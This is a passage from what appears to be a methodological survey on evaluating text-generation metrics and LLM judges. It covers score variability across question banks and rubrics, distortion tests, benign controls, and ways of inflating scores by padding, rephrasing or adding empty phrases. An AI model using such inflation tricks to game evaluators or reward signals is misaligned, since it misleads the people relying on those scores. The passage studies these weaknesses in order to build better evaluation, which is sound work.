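Some studies report stable scores across repeated tests that all reuse the same questions. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write questions about collections of company documents, then tested how well AI agents could find the relevant passages. Six agents each answered the same questions three times. The standard deviation of an agent's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the three runs was between 0.002 and 0.022, depending on the agent.

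At the upper end, the variation is 2.2 points, several times that in the sign language reruns, even though the questions stayed the same. This variation comes from the systems under test, because the agents searched the documents again each time. Sharma and colleagues state that their repeats do not measure the effect of regenerating the questions.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when they should, and it draws new items for each version of the test. In each conversation, the model gets some general rules and then further facts one at a time. After each fact, it must say whether the conclusion still holds. Eight models took 20 versions of two kinds of task, with 30 conversations per version. The intraclass correlation was 0.949, so about 95% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between models and tasks, and about 5% from the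 choice of version.

However, a program writes these conversations. It builds a random network of rules and exceptions, fills it with invented words such as "Kitylu", uses a template to turn each link into a sentence, and works out the correct answers by a fixed procedure. A language model only helped extend the list of properties the program can use. The 20 draws therefore show how much the scores depend on which items are drawn, but not how much they would vary if a language model wrote the questions.

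The correlation is also high partly because average accuracies ranged so widely, from 47% to 93%. The standard deviation between versions was 2.4 to 5.4 percentage points, much larger than in the sign language reruns, mostly because each version had only 30 conversations. On one of the two tasks, six of the eight models averaged between 87% and 93%. For those six alone, the published figures imply an intraclass correlation of only about 0.3. A single version of the test would separate the weakest models from the strongest, but it would often rank the strong ones in the wrong order.

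### Other full reruns

Published full reruns are rare. *Cross-Examination Framework* reports another example, with ten runs at each number of questions. Bloom, a tool that generates tests of AI behaviour, has also been used to generate repeated test suites. Most of the other evidence comes from rubrics, which work much like question banks. A model writes a list of criteria for a task, and a judge checks them one by one.

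*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately for individual pieces of work. A model wrote three rubrics for each programming task, and a judge graded four solutions per task five times with each rubric. Scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 0.020 when the judge reused the same rubric. The solution's average score had a standard deviation of 0.081 across rubrics, about four times as large. If scores run from 0 to 1, 0.081 is about 8 points on a 100-point scale, which is within the range estimated above for a single translation.

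The three sets of rubrics distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones almost equally well. Averaged over 77 tasks, the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one was 84.2% with two of the sets and 81.8% with the third. As in the sign language reruns, the averages varied much less than the individual scores.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports similar stability for a method that learns a set of rubrics from examples of human preferences. Five runs of the whole process gave standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.4 points on four benchmarks, compared with about 0.1 for the same judges without the rubrics. Each run learned from different examples, so not all of the extra variation comes from how the model wrote the rubrics.

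Two other studies found much larger changes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether rubrics written by models can serve as reward signals for training. It first reports results from one rubric for each of 45 difficult cases, then repeats the test with three to six new rubrics per case. The main rate fell from 71% to 63.3% for rubrics by Claude Opus 4.8, from 96% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 98% to 82.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Opus, the verdict on 27 of the 45 cases depended on which rubric the test used. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the fall for Opus. The other two falls are larger than chance would usually produce, so something else may have raised the original figures.

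The largest swings come from LiveMCPBench, which tests how well AI agents use software tools. Its evaluator writes a new list of key points for each task every time it runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same set-up 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is about as much variation as there would be if each of the benchmark's 95 tasks had an independent two-in-three chance of success in every run, which would give a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

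Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute this spread to the evaluator, but the agent apparently also redid the tasks in each run. To measure the evaluator's share, someone would have to grade one saved set of the agent's attempts repeatedly, as the sign language researchers did with their translations.

### Fixed and fresh question banks

A laboratory that has built a question bank can publish it for everyone to use, or let each user generate a new one. A published bank makes comparisons fairer because all systems face the same questions. It also lets other researchers look for faulty questions and check claims about particular sentences. But any accidental bias in the bank becomes permanent. If the bank happens to contain three questions about a fact that one system tends to get wrong, that system is at a disadvantage in every comparison, and repeated scoring with the same questions won't reveal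 it.

Ranum and colleagues conclude that other researchers need the exact bank to reproduce an analysis of individual questions, but not to compare systems. Their results support the claim about comparing systems for gaps of more than about a point on these two test sets. For smaller gaps, or for scores of single texts, two laboratories with different banks could reach different conclusions.

Developers can also train their systems on a published bank, deliberately or by accident. Generating new questions about the same texts gives little protection, since 72% to 78% of the questions would be the same. The reference translations are also public, and a system that has memorized them would do well on any bank drawn from them, so only new texts would solve this problem.

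Bentham and Srikumar offer a compromise for simulated material. Each test in their benchmark has a number, which the program uses as the seed for all its random choices. Anyone who enters 118 should get the same simulated research project and the same questions, while an unused number produces a new test. Users can share a test by giving its number and switch to a new one if it leaks. But a language model writes part of each project, and even with a fixed seed, a different server or graphics card can change what the model writes. Keeping an exact copy therefore requires saving the files as well.

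For short texts, publishing several question banks would combine most of the advantages. Generating ten Phoenix-2014T banks takes about four hours on one graphics card, and scoring another system on all ten takes 20 to 30 minutes. Averaging over the ten would reduce the largest bank error from 0.34 points to about 0.11. Every system would be scored on the same questions, and users could see from the differences between banks how much the choice of questions affects the scores.

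## Experiments that distort the content

An evaluator that gave every text the same score would pass any rerun test. To find out whether a score depends on a text's meaning, researchers deliberately distort the text and measure how far the score falls. A distortion might introduce a false date, remove a fact, or swap two names.

### How a distortion test works

The experimenter takes a text of known quality, makes a copy with a known error, and works out how far the score should fall. An evaluator then scores both versions, and the experimenter compares the actual fall with the predicted one and with the run-to-run variation. If each version gets one run with its own question bank, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the size of the fall relative to chance is

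$$z = \frac{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{distorted}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

In the sign language reruns, the score of a single translation probably had a standard deviation of 4 to 9 points. If it is 5 points and a distortion should lower the score by 5 points, then $z$ is 0.7, and the damaged version will score higher than the intact one in about a quarter of comparisons. The average over a whole test set has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the same drop would be unmistakable there. Scoring both versions with the same question bank removes much of the noise, but the result then applies only to that bank.

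The right prediction depends on which text the questions come from.

| Distortion | Questions from the reference | Questions from the judged text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a true fact | score falls | little change |
| Replace a true fact with a false one | score falls | score falls |
| Add a false claim | little change | score falls |

An early systematic version of this test is *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2021). It sets five conditions that a measure of factual accuracy should meet, the most important being sensitivity to the degree of error. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), a program inserts errors into reference summaries, for example by swapping names or negating verbs, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the number of errors and the score. They tested ten metrics this way, some of them based on questions. Two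 versions of ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, often failed and sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

### One false fact in twenty

Suppose a text states twenty facts, one of them false, and each question tests one fact chosen at random. A single question misses the false fact 95% of the time, so $m$ questions all miss it with probability $0.95^m$.

| Questions | Chance of missing the false fact | Standard deviation of the score |
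|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 36% | 4.9 points |
| 40 | 13% | 3.4 points |
| 59 | 5% | 2.8 points |

The score falls by five points on average, regardless of the number of questions. With ten questions, though, a single run will most likely give a perfect score, since the text scores 100% in 60% of runs, 90% in about 32%, and 80% or less in the rest.

If the laboratory saves one bank of ten questions and reuses it, either every run catches the error or none does.

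Spreading the questions over different facts helps more than the table indicates. If each question covered a different fact, ten questions would miss the error half the time and twenty would always catch it. Ranum and colleagues approximate this for short sentences by generating questions about each content unit.

### Sentences with flipped meanings

Ranum and colleagues tested their question-generating evaluator on PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs in seven languages. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words. In some pairs they mean the same thing, while in others a swap or a change of word order has altered the meaning. The sentence about the Tabaci River comes from this collection.

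The evaluator wrote about ten questions on one sentence of each pair and answered them from the other. In English, true paraphrases scored 95.4% on average and flipped pairs scored 55.7%. A flipped pair typically failed four or five questions, while true paraphrases failed about one question for every two pairs.

Ranum and colleagues consider 55.7% reasonable because each flip changes only one or two parts of the sentence, and most questions still have the same answer. The Tabaci example supports this because the candidate with the wrong country still scored 62.5%. But the researchers don't predict how many questions each flip should affect, so the result shows that the score falls but not whether the size of the fall is right.

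The fall of about 40 points is over a hundred times the largest standard deviation of a system's score in the sign language reruns, and at least four times the estimated run-to-run variation for a single sentence. These comparisons mix different kinds of text, because the fall was measured on PAWS-X and the reruns used weather forecasts and everyday Chinese phrases.

Averages also hide many individual failures. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen flipped pair, which would be 50% for a metric that ignored the flip. It was 87.5% in English, 79.0% in Korean and 83% on average across the seven languages, compared with 61% for BLEU. About one comparison in eight was therefore still wrong in English.

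Some kinds of error are probably easier to miss than others. In the English sentences, the correct answers to the questions included 92% of the numerals and 83% of the nouns, but only 16% of the auxiliary verbs and 20% of subordinating conjunctions such as "if". A wrong number is therefore likely to change the answer to at least one question, while changing "may" to "will" could alter the meaning just as much without affecting any answer.

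### Degrees of similarity

A useful score should also fall further when the damage is worse. Ranum and colleagues tested this with undistorted pairs of subtitles from OpusParcus, a film and television collection in six languages. Two people rated how close each pair was in meaning, from 1 for unrelated lines to 4 for a clean paraphrase, and the collection gives the average of their ratings.

Across 20,378 pairs, the evaluator's average score rose from 9 in the lowest of four similarity bands to 72 in the highest, while BLEU rose only from 9 to 14. The rank correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.55 for the evaluator and 0.28 for BLEU.

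The correlation of 0.55 is moderate, perhaps partly because the subtitles are short. The evaluator wrote about three questions per line, so a single answer changed the score by about 31 points. Even the clean paraphrases lost 28 points, compared with fewer than five on PAWS-X. Some of that loss may come from the wording rather than the meaning, so a distortion test also needs harmless rewordings for comparison.

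### Masked videos

In another experiment, Ranum and colleagues damaged the sign language videos instead of the text. They covered the signers' hands or faces, shuffled the frames, or replaced the visual signal with noise. Six systems translated the damaged videos, and the question-generating evaluator scored their translations. The table gives each score as a percentage of the same system's score on the intact videos.

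| Damage | Phoenix-2014T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands covered | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face covered | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames shuffled | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

These results mix the behaviour of the evaluator with that of the translation systems. When covering the hands leaves 80% of the score, the system may still have produced a mostly correct forecast, using the signer's face and the usual content of forecasts. The same score could also come from a poor forecast that the evaluator scored too highly.

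A second version of the experiment partly supports the first explanation. The original masks followed the outline of the hands, so they could still reveal the hands' shape. When the researchers covered the hands with rectangles instead, the systems lost roughly ten more percentage points. Some of the score that remained with the original masks had therefore come from information left in the video.

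Ranum and colleagues use the experiment to study how much the translation systems rely on each part of the signing. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the evaluator works. To test the evaluator, someone would have to read the translations of the damaged videos and count the facts that remain.

The noise condition comes closest to a test of the evaluator, because a translation made from noise cannot depend on what the signer said. On Phoenix-2014T, these translations still got 8% to 15% of the normal score, or roughly 4 to 10 points, which is in effect the evaluator's minimum score on weather forecasts. BLEU kept only 1% to 5% of its normal score under the same conditions, probably because it rewards matching sequences of up to four words, while a system can get a question right by guessing one common word, such as "rain".

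### Five levels of error

Gharsallah and colleagues distorted the text directly and in steps. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia, and made five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase. To make the other four, a program picked out phrases that state facts, a language model ranked them by importance, and the program divided the top 80% into four groups. A language model then replaced one more group with plausible falsehoods in each successive version.

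In an answer about American independence, for example, July 4, 1776 becomes August 5, 1776 at the first level of error and August 5, 1781 at the second. By the fourth level, Spain has replaced Britain as the colonies' former ruler.

None of the metrics in this study generates questions. The first group extracts claims. The best known, from the RAGAS toolkit, uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into single claims, then checks which claims in each text are supported by the other. A variant that takes less compute does the checking with a small model trained to tell whether one sentence implies another. The second group consists of language-model judges that read the answer and the reference and give a grade from 1 to 5.

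A perfect metric would have a correlation of −1 with the level of error.

| Metric | Language model | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims, cheaper variant | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims, cheaper variant | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge | five others | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.81 |

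The claim-extracting metrics tracked the damage more closely than any judge did. Llama 3.3 70B provides the fairest comparison because it appears in both groups, and it did better at splitting text into claims than at giving grades. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, close to the 20% of facts that the program had left unchanged.

The design of the test also favoured claim extraction. Each level makes another group of facts false, which lowers the share of correct facts that a claim-extracting metric calculates. The judges are instructed to emphasize how much the errors matter, so a judge may reasonably give the same grade to an answer with one wrong date and an answer with two. The judges also had only five grades for five levels, so giving two levels the same grade lowers their correlation.

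### Missing facts

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested whether metrics notice omissions. Their score is the share of relevant facts in a set of source texts that a response includes. They compared three ways to calculate it:

- The claim-based metric splits the sources and the response into single statements, then checks which source statements the response implies.
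- The question-based metric writes questions about the texts, removes duplicates and irrelevant questions, answers the rest from each text, and compares the answers.
- The single-prompt metric gives everything to a language model at once and asks it to list the facts that the response covers and the facts that it leaves out.

The first test used 1,200 responses from WikiContradict, a collection of Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. People had marked whether each response drew on both passages, one or neither. The score should be 1 if the response drew on both, 0 if it drew on neither, and anything in between if it drew on one.

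The single prompt matched these labels significantly more often than the question-based metric did with four of the five language models tested, and there was no clear difference with the fifth. The claim-based metric did worst with all five.

A person also checked the three metrics' lists of covered and missing facts for 50 responses, without knowing which metric had produced which list.

| Metric | Lists with no errors | Most common errors | Where they arose |
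|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-based | 48% | facts marked as covered when missing, or the reverse | comparing statements out of context |
| Question-based | 66% | overlooked facts and duplicates | writing questions and removing unsuitable ones |
| Single prompt | 88% | wrongly marked and overlooked facts | the only step |

Errors accumulate across the four steps of the question-based metric. If each step handled 90% of responses correctly, only 66% of the final lists would be free of errors. Most of the metric's errors occurred before it answered any questions. Once it had a suitable question, it was better than the claim-based metric at determining whether the response contained the fact, probably because it could read the whole text when answering.

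The gap between 66% and 88% isn't entirely due to the method, because the researchers checked each metric with the language model that suited it best. That was gpt-oss-20b for the questions and the much larger Llama 4 for the single prompt.

The second test gave a different result. It used 500 items from ConflictBank, each with four artificially generated texts, one supporting a true fact and three supporting a false version. The question-based metric did significantly better with three of the five models, and the single prompt did significantly better with one. In a small sample of results from the model with the widest gap, Dejl and colleagues found that the single prompt sometimes failed to recognize a fact when the source and the response worded it differently, while the question-based metric usually extracted the same answer from both.

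The question-based metric also depended less on the choice of model. Its average accuracy over the two tests had a standard deviation of 0.009 across the five models, compared with 0.044 for the single prompt. A laboratory that must use a particular model, or expects to replace it, may prefer the question-based metric even though the best single prompt was slightly more accurate overall (0.85 against 0.81).

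### Why the two studies favour different methods

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines outperform judges, while Dejl and colleagues call their single prompt surprisingly effective. Differences in what the language models had to produce explain much of this conflict. The judges in the first study gave a grade, whereas the single prompt in the second had the model list individual facts. A program then calculated the share of those facts that the response covered. This method therefore did much the same job as a claim-extracting pipeline, but in one step. Both results are compatible with the view that listing and counting facts works better than choosing an overall grade.

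The tests also required different levels of precision. In the first study, a metric had to rank five versions of an answer to do well. In WikiContradict, any score between 0 and 1 was correct for a response that used one of the two passages.

In one published example, two passages contradict each other about whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022, and the response is that it does. The single prompt gave a score of 0.33, based on one covered fact and two missing ones. The question-based metric included two overlapping questions about Windows Server and an irrelevant one about Windows 11, which lowered its score to 0.2 or less. Both scores count as correct, although the first is at least 1.6 times the second.

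Claim extraction ranked first in one study and last in the other, possibly because the texts differed. Gharsallah and colleagues distorted answers by changing a few phrases at a time, so most claims had a nearly identical counterpart in the reference. Dejl and colleagues' metric had to match statements from separately written texts, without the surrounding sentences to show what they meant.

Running all these metrics on the same five levels of error would show how much each explanation matters. Repeating the runs would also help, because neither study reports how much its scores vary when the whole metric is rerun. Without that information, we can't compare the effect of a distortion with run-to-run variation, as we roughly can for PAWS-X.

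### Small edits to long reports

A few errors in a long report should change its score only slightly, so they are hard to detect. In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written reports about difficult research questions. They had a language model remove one to three facts from each report, or add one to three that the report lacked, and counted how often the score moved in the right direction.

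The main metric extracts claims and matches them to a network of facts and conclusions that experts helped build. Its score changed in the right direction in 57.4% to 79.6% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the aspect of quality. When a judge graded the report from 0 to 10 without seeing the network, its score changed in the right direction in only 14.8% to 22.2% of cases.

The judge had a harder task because it had no list of the facts the report should contain, so a missing fact was unlikely to lower its grade. The added facts came from the same network that the claim-matching metric uses for scoring. In FBI, a 2024 test with 2,400 examples, judges likewise missed more than half of the deliberate errors on average and did better when they were given a reference answer, according to Gharsallah and colleagues.

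The low end of the claim-matching metric's range, 57.4%, is not far above chance. A score that moved at random would go in the right direction half the time, so scoring the unedited reports a second time would have been a useful comparison. The paper gives the sample size as 120 reports, but none of the four percentages is possible with 120, while all four are possible with 54 or 108. With 54 reports, the margin of error on the 57.4% is about 13 points either way.

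The same paper shows that a steady score can be insensitive. When the researchers switched between three language models, the judge's grade for coverage varied by 3.9% of its scale, slightly less than the 4.4% for the claim-matching metric. A laboratory using only this figure would choose the judge, even though its grade rarely changed when facts were added or removed. On the other aspects of quality in the published table, the judge's grades varied more than the metric's scores.

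Dong and colleagues also have a question-based score, for which a language model takes an exam using only the report. They did not include it in the test with edited reports, but it would probably miss many small edits. If a report contains 500 facts, an editor removes three, and an exam has 40 questions about randomly chosen facts, the exam will miss all three removals 79% of the time.

### Scores that stop falling

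A score can respond well to slight damage but hardly change as the damage gets worse. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this with workflows, which list the steps of a task and the order in which to do them. They started with 4,973 workflows and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps. None of their seven metrics generates questions or extracts claims. One is a judge, GPT-4o, and the others compare the words, meanings or structure of the damaged workflow with those of the original. The table shows scores from three of the metrics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

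| Steps removed | Structure | Judge | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

As more steps were removed, the structural score fell at a nearly constant rate. The judge's score dropped sharply at first, then by only 0.04 between 30% and 50% removal. This is probably due in part to the judge's instructions, which call for a score of 2 out of 5 when a workflow omits several key steps. A workflow missing 30% of its steps may already get a 2, which leaves little room for a lower score when more are removed.

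BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, rose when the researchers removed more steps. This happened because they compared the two lists position by position, first step with first step and second with second, and stopped at the end of the shorter list. Removing a step shifts every later step out of position, but a very short list contains only early steps, which are more likely to be in their original places.

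If Kanda and colleagues had compared only intact workflows with half-empty ones, they would have seen all three scores fall and missed both problems. The typical workflow has only six steps, so removing "10%" of them means removing one, or 17%. Part of the judge's sharp initial drop therefore reflects damage heavier than 10%.

Question-based scores can stop falling once most questions fail. Many CSL-Daily sentences, for example, scored zero before any distortion. Further errors in those translations could not lower the score, so a distortion test on them would make the evaluator look insensitive.

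Kanda and colleagues also show how a reliable fall in the average score can hide missed errors in individual texts. They suggest flagging a workflow when its structural score drops below 0.75, which is close to the average for workflows missing 30% of their steps. Because individual scores fall on both sides of that average, the threshold missed 41.6% of those workflows. It caught 99.7% of the workflows missing half their steps. A higher threshold would catch more of the moderate damage, but it would also flag more workflows that had only been reworded. Even at 0.75, it flagged 9.8% of the workflows in which 30% of the steps had been reworded without changing their meaning.

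## Controls for rewording, padding and faulty distortions

A distorted text differs from the original in its wording as well as its meaning, so a lower score may show only that the evaluator reacts to edits. In the Tabaci example with eight questions, suppose a candidate correctly says that the Tabaci "flows into" the Leurda in Romania, but a strict answerer doesn't count this as describing a tributary. The two questions with the answer "tributary" fail, and the score is 75%. If the candidate also puts the river in Hungary, three more questions fail and the score is 37.5%. Of the 62.5-point drop from the original sentence, 25 points come from a harmless change of wording.

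The remedy is a benign control, an edit of similar size that leaves the meaning intact. The experimenter makes a distorted copy and a reworded copy of each text, and subtracts the second fall in score from the first:

$$(s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{distorted}}) - (s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{benign}}) = s_{\text{benign}} - s_{\text{distorted}}$$

The intact score cancels out of the difference. In the example, the difference of 37.5 points equals the weight of the three questions about the country. PAWS-X has such a control built in, because the gap of about 40 points between its true paraphrases and its flipped pairs is a difference of this kind.

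Recent toolkits for testing language-model judges routinely pair edits that should change a verdict with edits that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits meant to reverse the verdict with paraphrases and layout changes. *MAWILE* (2026) specifies, for every type of edit, the expected effect on the verdict and how to check that the edit worked.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

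Ranum and colleagues measured invariance with texts that several people had translated. They chose one human translation of each source text, wrote questions about it, and answered them from the other translations. A good content metric should give these other translations similar scores, well above those of unrelated sentences.

For each source text $g$, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of the scores. They averaged both over all the source texts, giving $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma$, and calculated the average score of unrelated sentences, $\bar f$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

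$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar f}{\bar\sigma}$$

Suppose two translations of one text score 90 and 70, and two translations of another both score 100. The means are 80 and 100, and the standard deviations are 10 and 0, so $\bar\mu$ is 90 and $\bar\sigma$ is 5. If unrelated sentences average 2, the ratio is (90 − 2)/5, or 17.6.

The researchers used two collections from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The WMT19 collection has 1,997 source texts whose German translations people had deliberately paraphrased, and the WMT21 collection has 991 source texts with independent translations.

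| Collection | BLEU | Question-generating evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| WMT19 | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| WMT21 | 3.1 | 23.0 |

On WMT19, BLEU scored equivalent translations only 16.5 points above unrelated sentences, and its scores for equivalent translations had an average standard deviation of 7.7 points. The comparison slightly favored BLEU, because the researchers normally wrote the questions from whichever translation had the highest average BLEU score against the others.

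A higher ratio doesn't always mean the scores vary less. The evaluator's gap on WMT19 can't exceed 100 points, so a ratio of 12.5 means its standard deviation was at most 8 points. If the gap was 80 points, the standard deviation was 6.4, not far below BLEU's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the larger gap, and rewording a single translation could still change its score by several points.

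The ratios are probably too high. Each source text had about 3.5 different translations on average, which left two or three to score after the researchers had chosen one for the questions. With two normally distributed scores, their formula underestimates the standard deviation by 44% on average, and it treats a text with only one remaining score as having no variation. These underestimates affect BLEU too, so the comparison between the metrics is more trustworthy than either ratio.

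Unrelated sentences are also easy for a metric to recognize. A metric that gave 90 to any sentence on the right topic and 0 to everything else would have a very high ratio, but it would miss every false date. The ratio therefore measures invariance, and measuring sensitivity still requires a test such as PAWS-X.

### Comparing the fall with ordinary human variation

A different approach measures how unusual the change in score is. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, for metrics that compare a collection of texts with a collection by human writers. The score $s$ is a distance, so a higher number is worse.

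Two sets of human texts also differ from each other by chance. The researchers drew two separate sets of human passages 200 times and measured the distance between them, which gave a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. They then expressed every result in those units, a step they call null standardization, and subtracted the result for harmless paraphrases:

$$z = \frac{s-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \Delta z = z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{benign}} = \frac{s_{\text{harm}}-s_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma_0}$$

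They count a distortion as detected only if the 95% interval for $\Delta z$ lies entirely above zero.

The test used 500 passages and nine kinds of damage, such as contradictions, reversed causes and shuffled sentences. A language model wrote the contradictions by changing up to three sentences per passage, and it paraphrased the same number of sentences for the control. The table shows $z$ for four metrics at the heaviest level of editing.

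| Metric | Contradiction | Reversed cause | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| Perplexity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Language-model judge | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

MAUVE, an established metric that compares the distributions of two collections, moved by 27.6 standard deviations in response to contradictions. Paraphrases moved it just as far, so without that control the result could have been mistaken for strong evidence that MAUVE detects contradictions. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another model, hardly responded to either edit.

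CHORD, the researchers' metric, compares the activations of a language model as it reads each passage together with a prompt about coherence. Its response to contradictions was five times the judge's, but it also reacted more to paraphrasing than the judge did. CHORD therefore scores better on the difference $\Delta z$, while the judge scores better on the ratio of responses to harmful and harmless changes.

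The same damage produces a higher $z$ in a larger collection of texts, because $\sigma_0$ is smaller, so $z$ doesn't directly measure the severity of the damage. A laboratory that adapted the method to a question-generating evaluator would have to generate new questions for every comparison of undamaged texts. Otherwise $\sigma_0$ would leave out the variation from the choice of questions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this control. A contradiction changes what the passage claims, while a paraphrase does not, so a metric could pass by responding to any change in the claims rather than to the loss of coherence. This is a problem for a coherence metric but not for a content metric, which should respond to such changes.

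### Harmless edits and padding

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran an earlier test of this kind on six metrics that check summaries against their sources. They scored summaries with errors and versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score than the original and the reworded version about the same score.

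QuestEval, the only one of the six metrics that generates open questions, did not give meaningfully higher scores when the errors were corrected. Several other metrics' scores changed a lot after harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval, for example, often gave lower scores when a summary expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not realize" instead of "mistakenly believed".

The researchers also appended random source sentences to the faulty summaries without fixing the errors. For four of the six metrics, this often raised scores at least as much as a real correction did. The exceptions were QuestEval and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. QuestEval's stability is not reassuring, though, because its scores did not respond to the corrections either.

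Some of this rise is arithmetic when the score measures the share of supported claims. Suppose an evaluator writes ten questions about a summary and two fail, giving a consistency score of 80%. If someone appends true sentences that lead to ten more questions, all of which succeed, the score rises to 90% even though both errors remain. A coverage score has a related weakness, since a "summary" that copied the entire source would answer every question. Padding tests therefore need a length limit or a separate measure of concision.

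Even sentences with no content can raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". Appending such phrases raised the scores of four metrics by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly as much as a real correction. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the score of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added an empty statement that the summary matched the document.

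GPT-4o-mini resisted both kinds of padding but sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the article. The researchers altered articles to support a false claim, then had the model score summaries that either followed the altered article or stated the real fact. It should have scored the summaries that followed the article higher, but in about 3% of cases it favored the ones that stated the real fact. With unaltered articles, it favored the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. An answerer could make the same mistake by giving the true date when the text contains a false one. Removing questions that the model can answer without the text reduces this risk.

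These results are for metrics from 2024 and earlier, but later work has found similar problems. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied harmless edits to summaries of long documents in three datasets. Scores from all six metrics tested changed to some degree, and BARTScore's fell consistently on legal texts even after mild rewording.

### Weaker texts with higher scores

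Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether a writer could raise a score without adding information, using seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 37 tests they degraded the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, which should lower the score significantly. In 30 others they made changes such as rephrasing the texts, adding empty sentences or making the claims more extreme, which should not raise the score significantly.

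| Metric | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) | Correlation with human ratings of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-5-mini | 5 | 19 | 0.48 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 26 | 0.45 |
| Judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 18 | 0.45 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Information-based, whole text | 15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Information-based, by statement | 3 | 0 | 0.21 |

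The judges agreed best with human ratings but were the easiest to manipulate. Rephrasing alone raised their scores significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of judge and dataset. This increase is an error if the score is supposed to measure only content, but a judge of overall quality may reasonably prefer a clearer text.

The last metric in the table is the closest to a question-generating evaluator. A language model splits the reference into single statements and checks whether the candidate supports each one. It does the same with a reference from an unrelated task, and the metric subtracts the second result from the first. Vague text that seems to support almost anything gains nothing, because it supports both references. The metric used Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge, so the improvement came from the method, not a better model.

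Passing the manipulation tests is not enough to validate a metric. The whole-text version never rewarded a manipulation, but it missed 15 of the 37 degradations. Random variation also makes these tests easier to pass, because a noisy metric is less likely to show a significant rise in score.

In one degradation, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each text from limited information, such as the headline and first paragraph of a news article. Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, scored these rewrites higher than the originals, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations for one set of summaries, 0.69 for one set of answers and 1.18 for a set of medical answers.

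Xu and colleagues conclude that judges give higher scores to plausible but shallow text. This is a reasonable interpretation of the results for the summaries. For the two sets of answers, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the question, so it answered from its own knowledge. Some of its answers may have been better than the originals, in which case the judge's higher scores were correct. Human ratings of the new answers would show whether they were better.

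A simpler precaution is to score outputs that should clearly fail. *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether models carry a changed fact through a whole scientific manuscript, does this before interpreting any model's results. Its baselines include programs that change nothing, return an empty document, only add hedging phrases, or return just the beginning of the manuscript. For a question-generating evaluator, similar baselines would be an empty text, an unrelated text and a page of filler.

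### A broken generator that looked like a finding

A distortion test also depends on the distortions being what the experimenter intended. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case where they were not. The study compared how well language-model judges distinguish faithful answers from false ones in Turkish and English. For the Turkish items, DeepSeek wrote both the faithful and the false answer from a Wikipedia passage.

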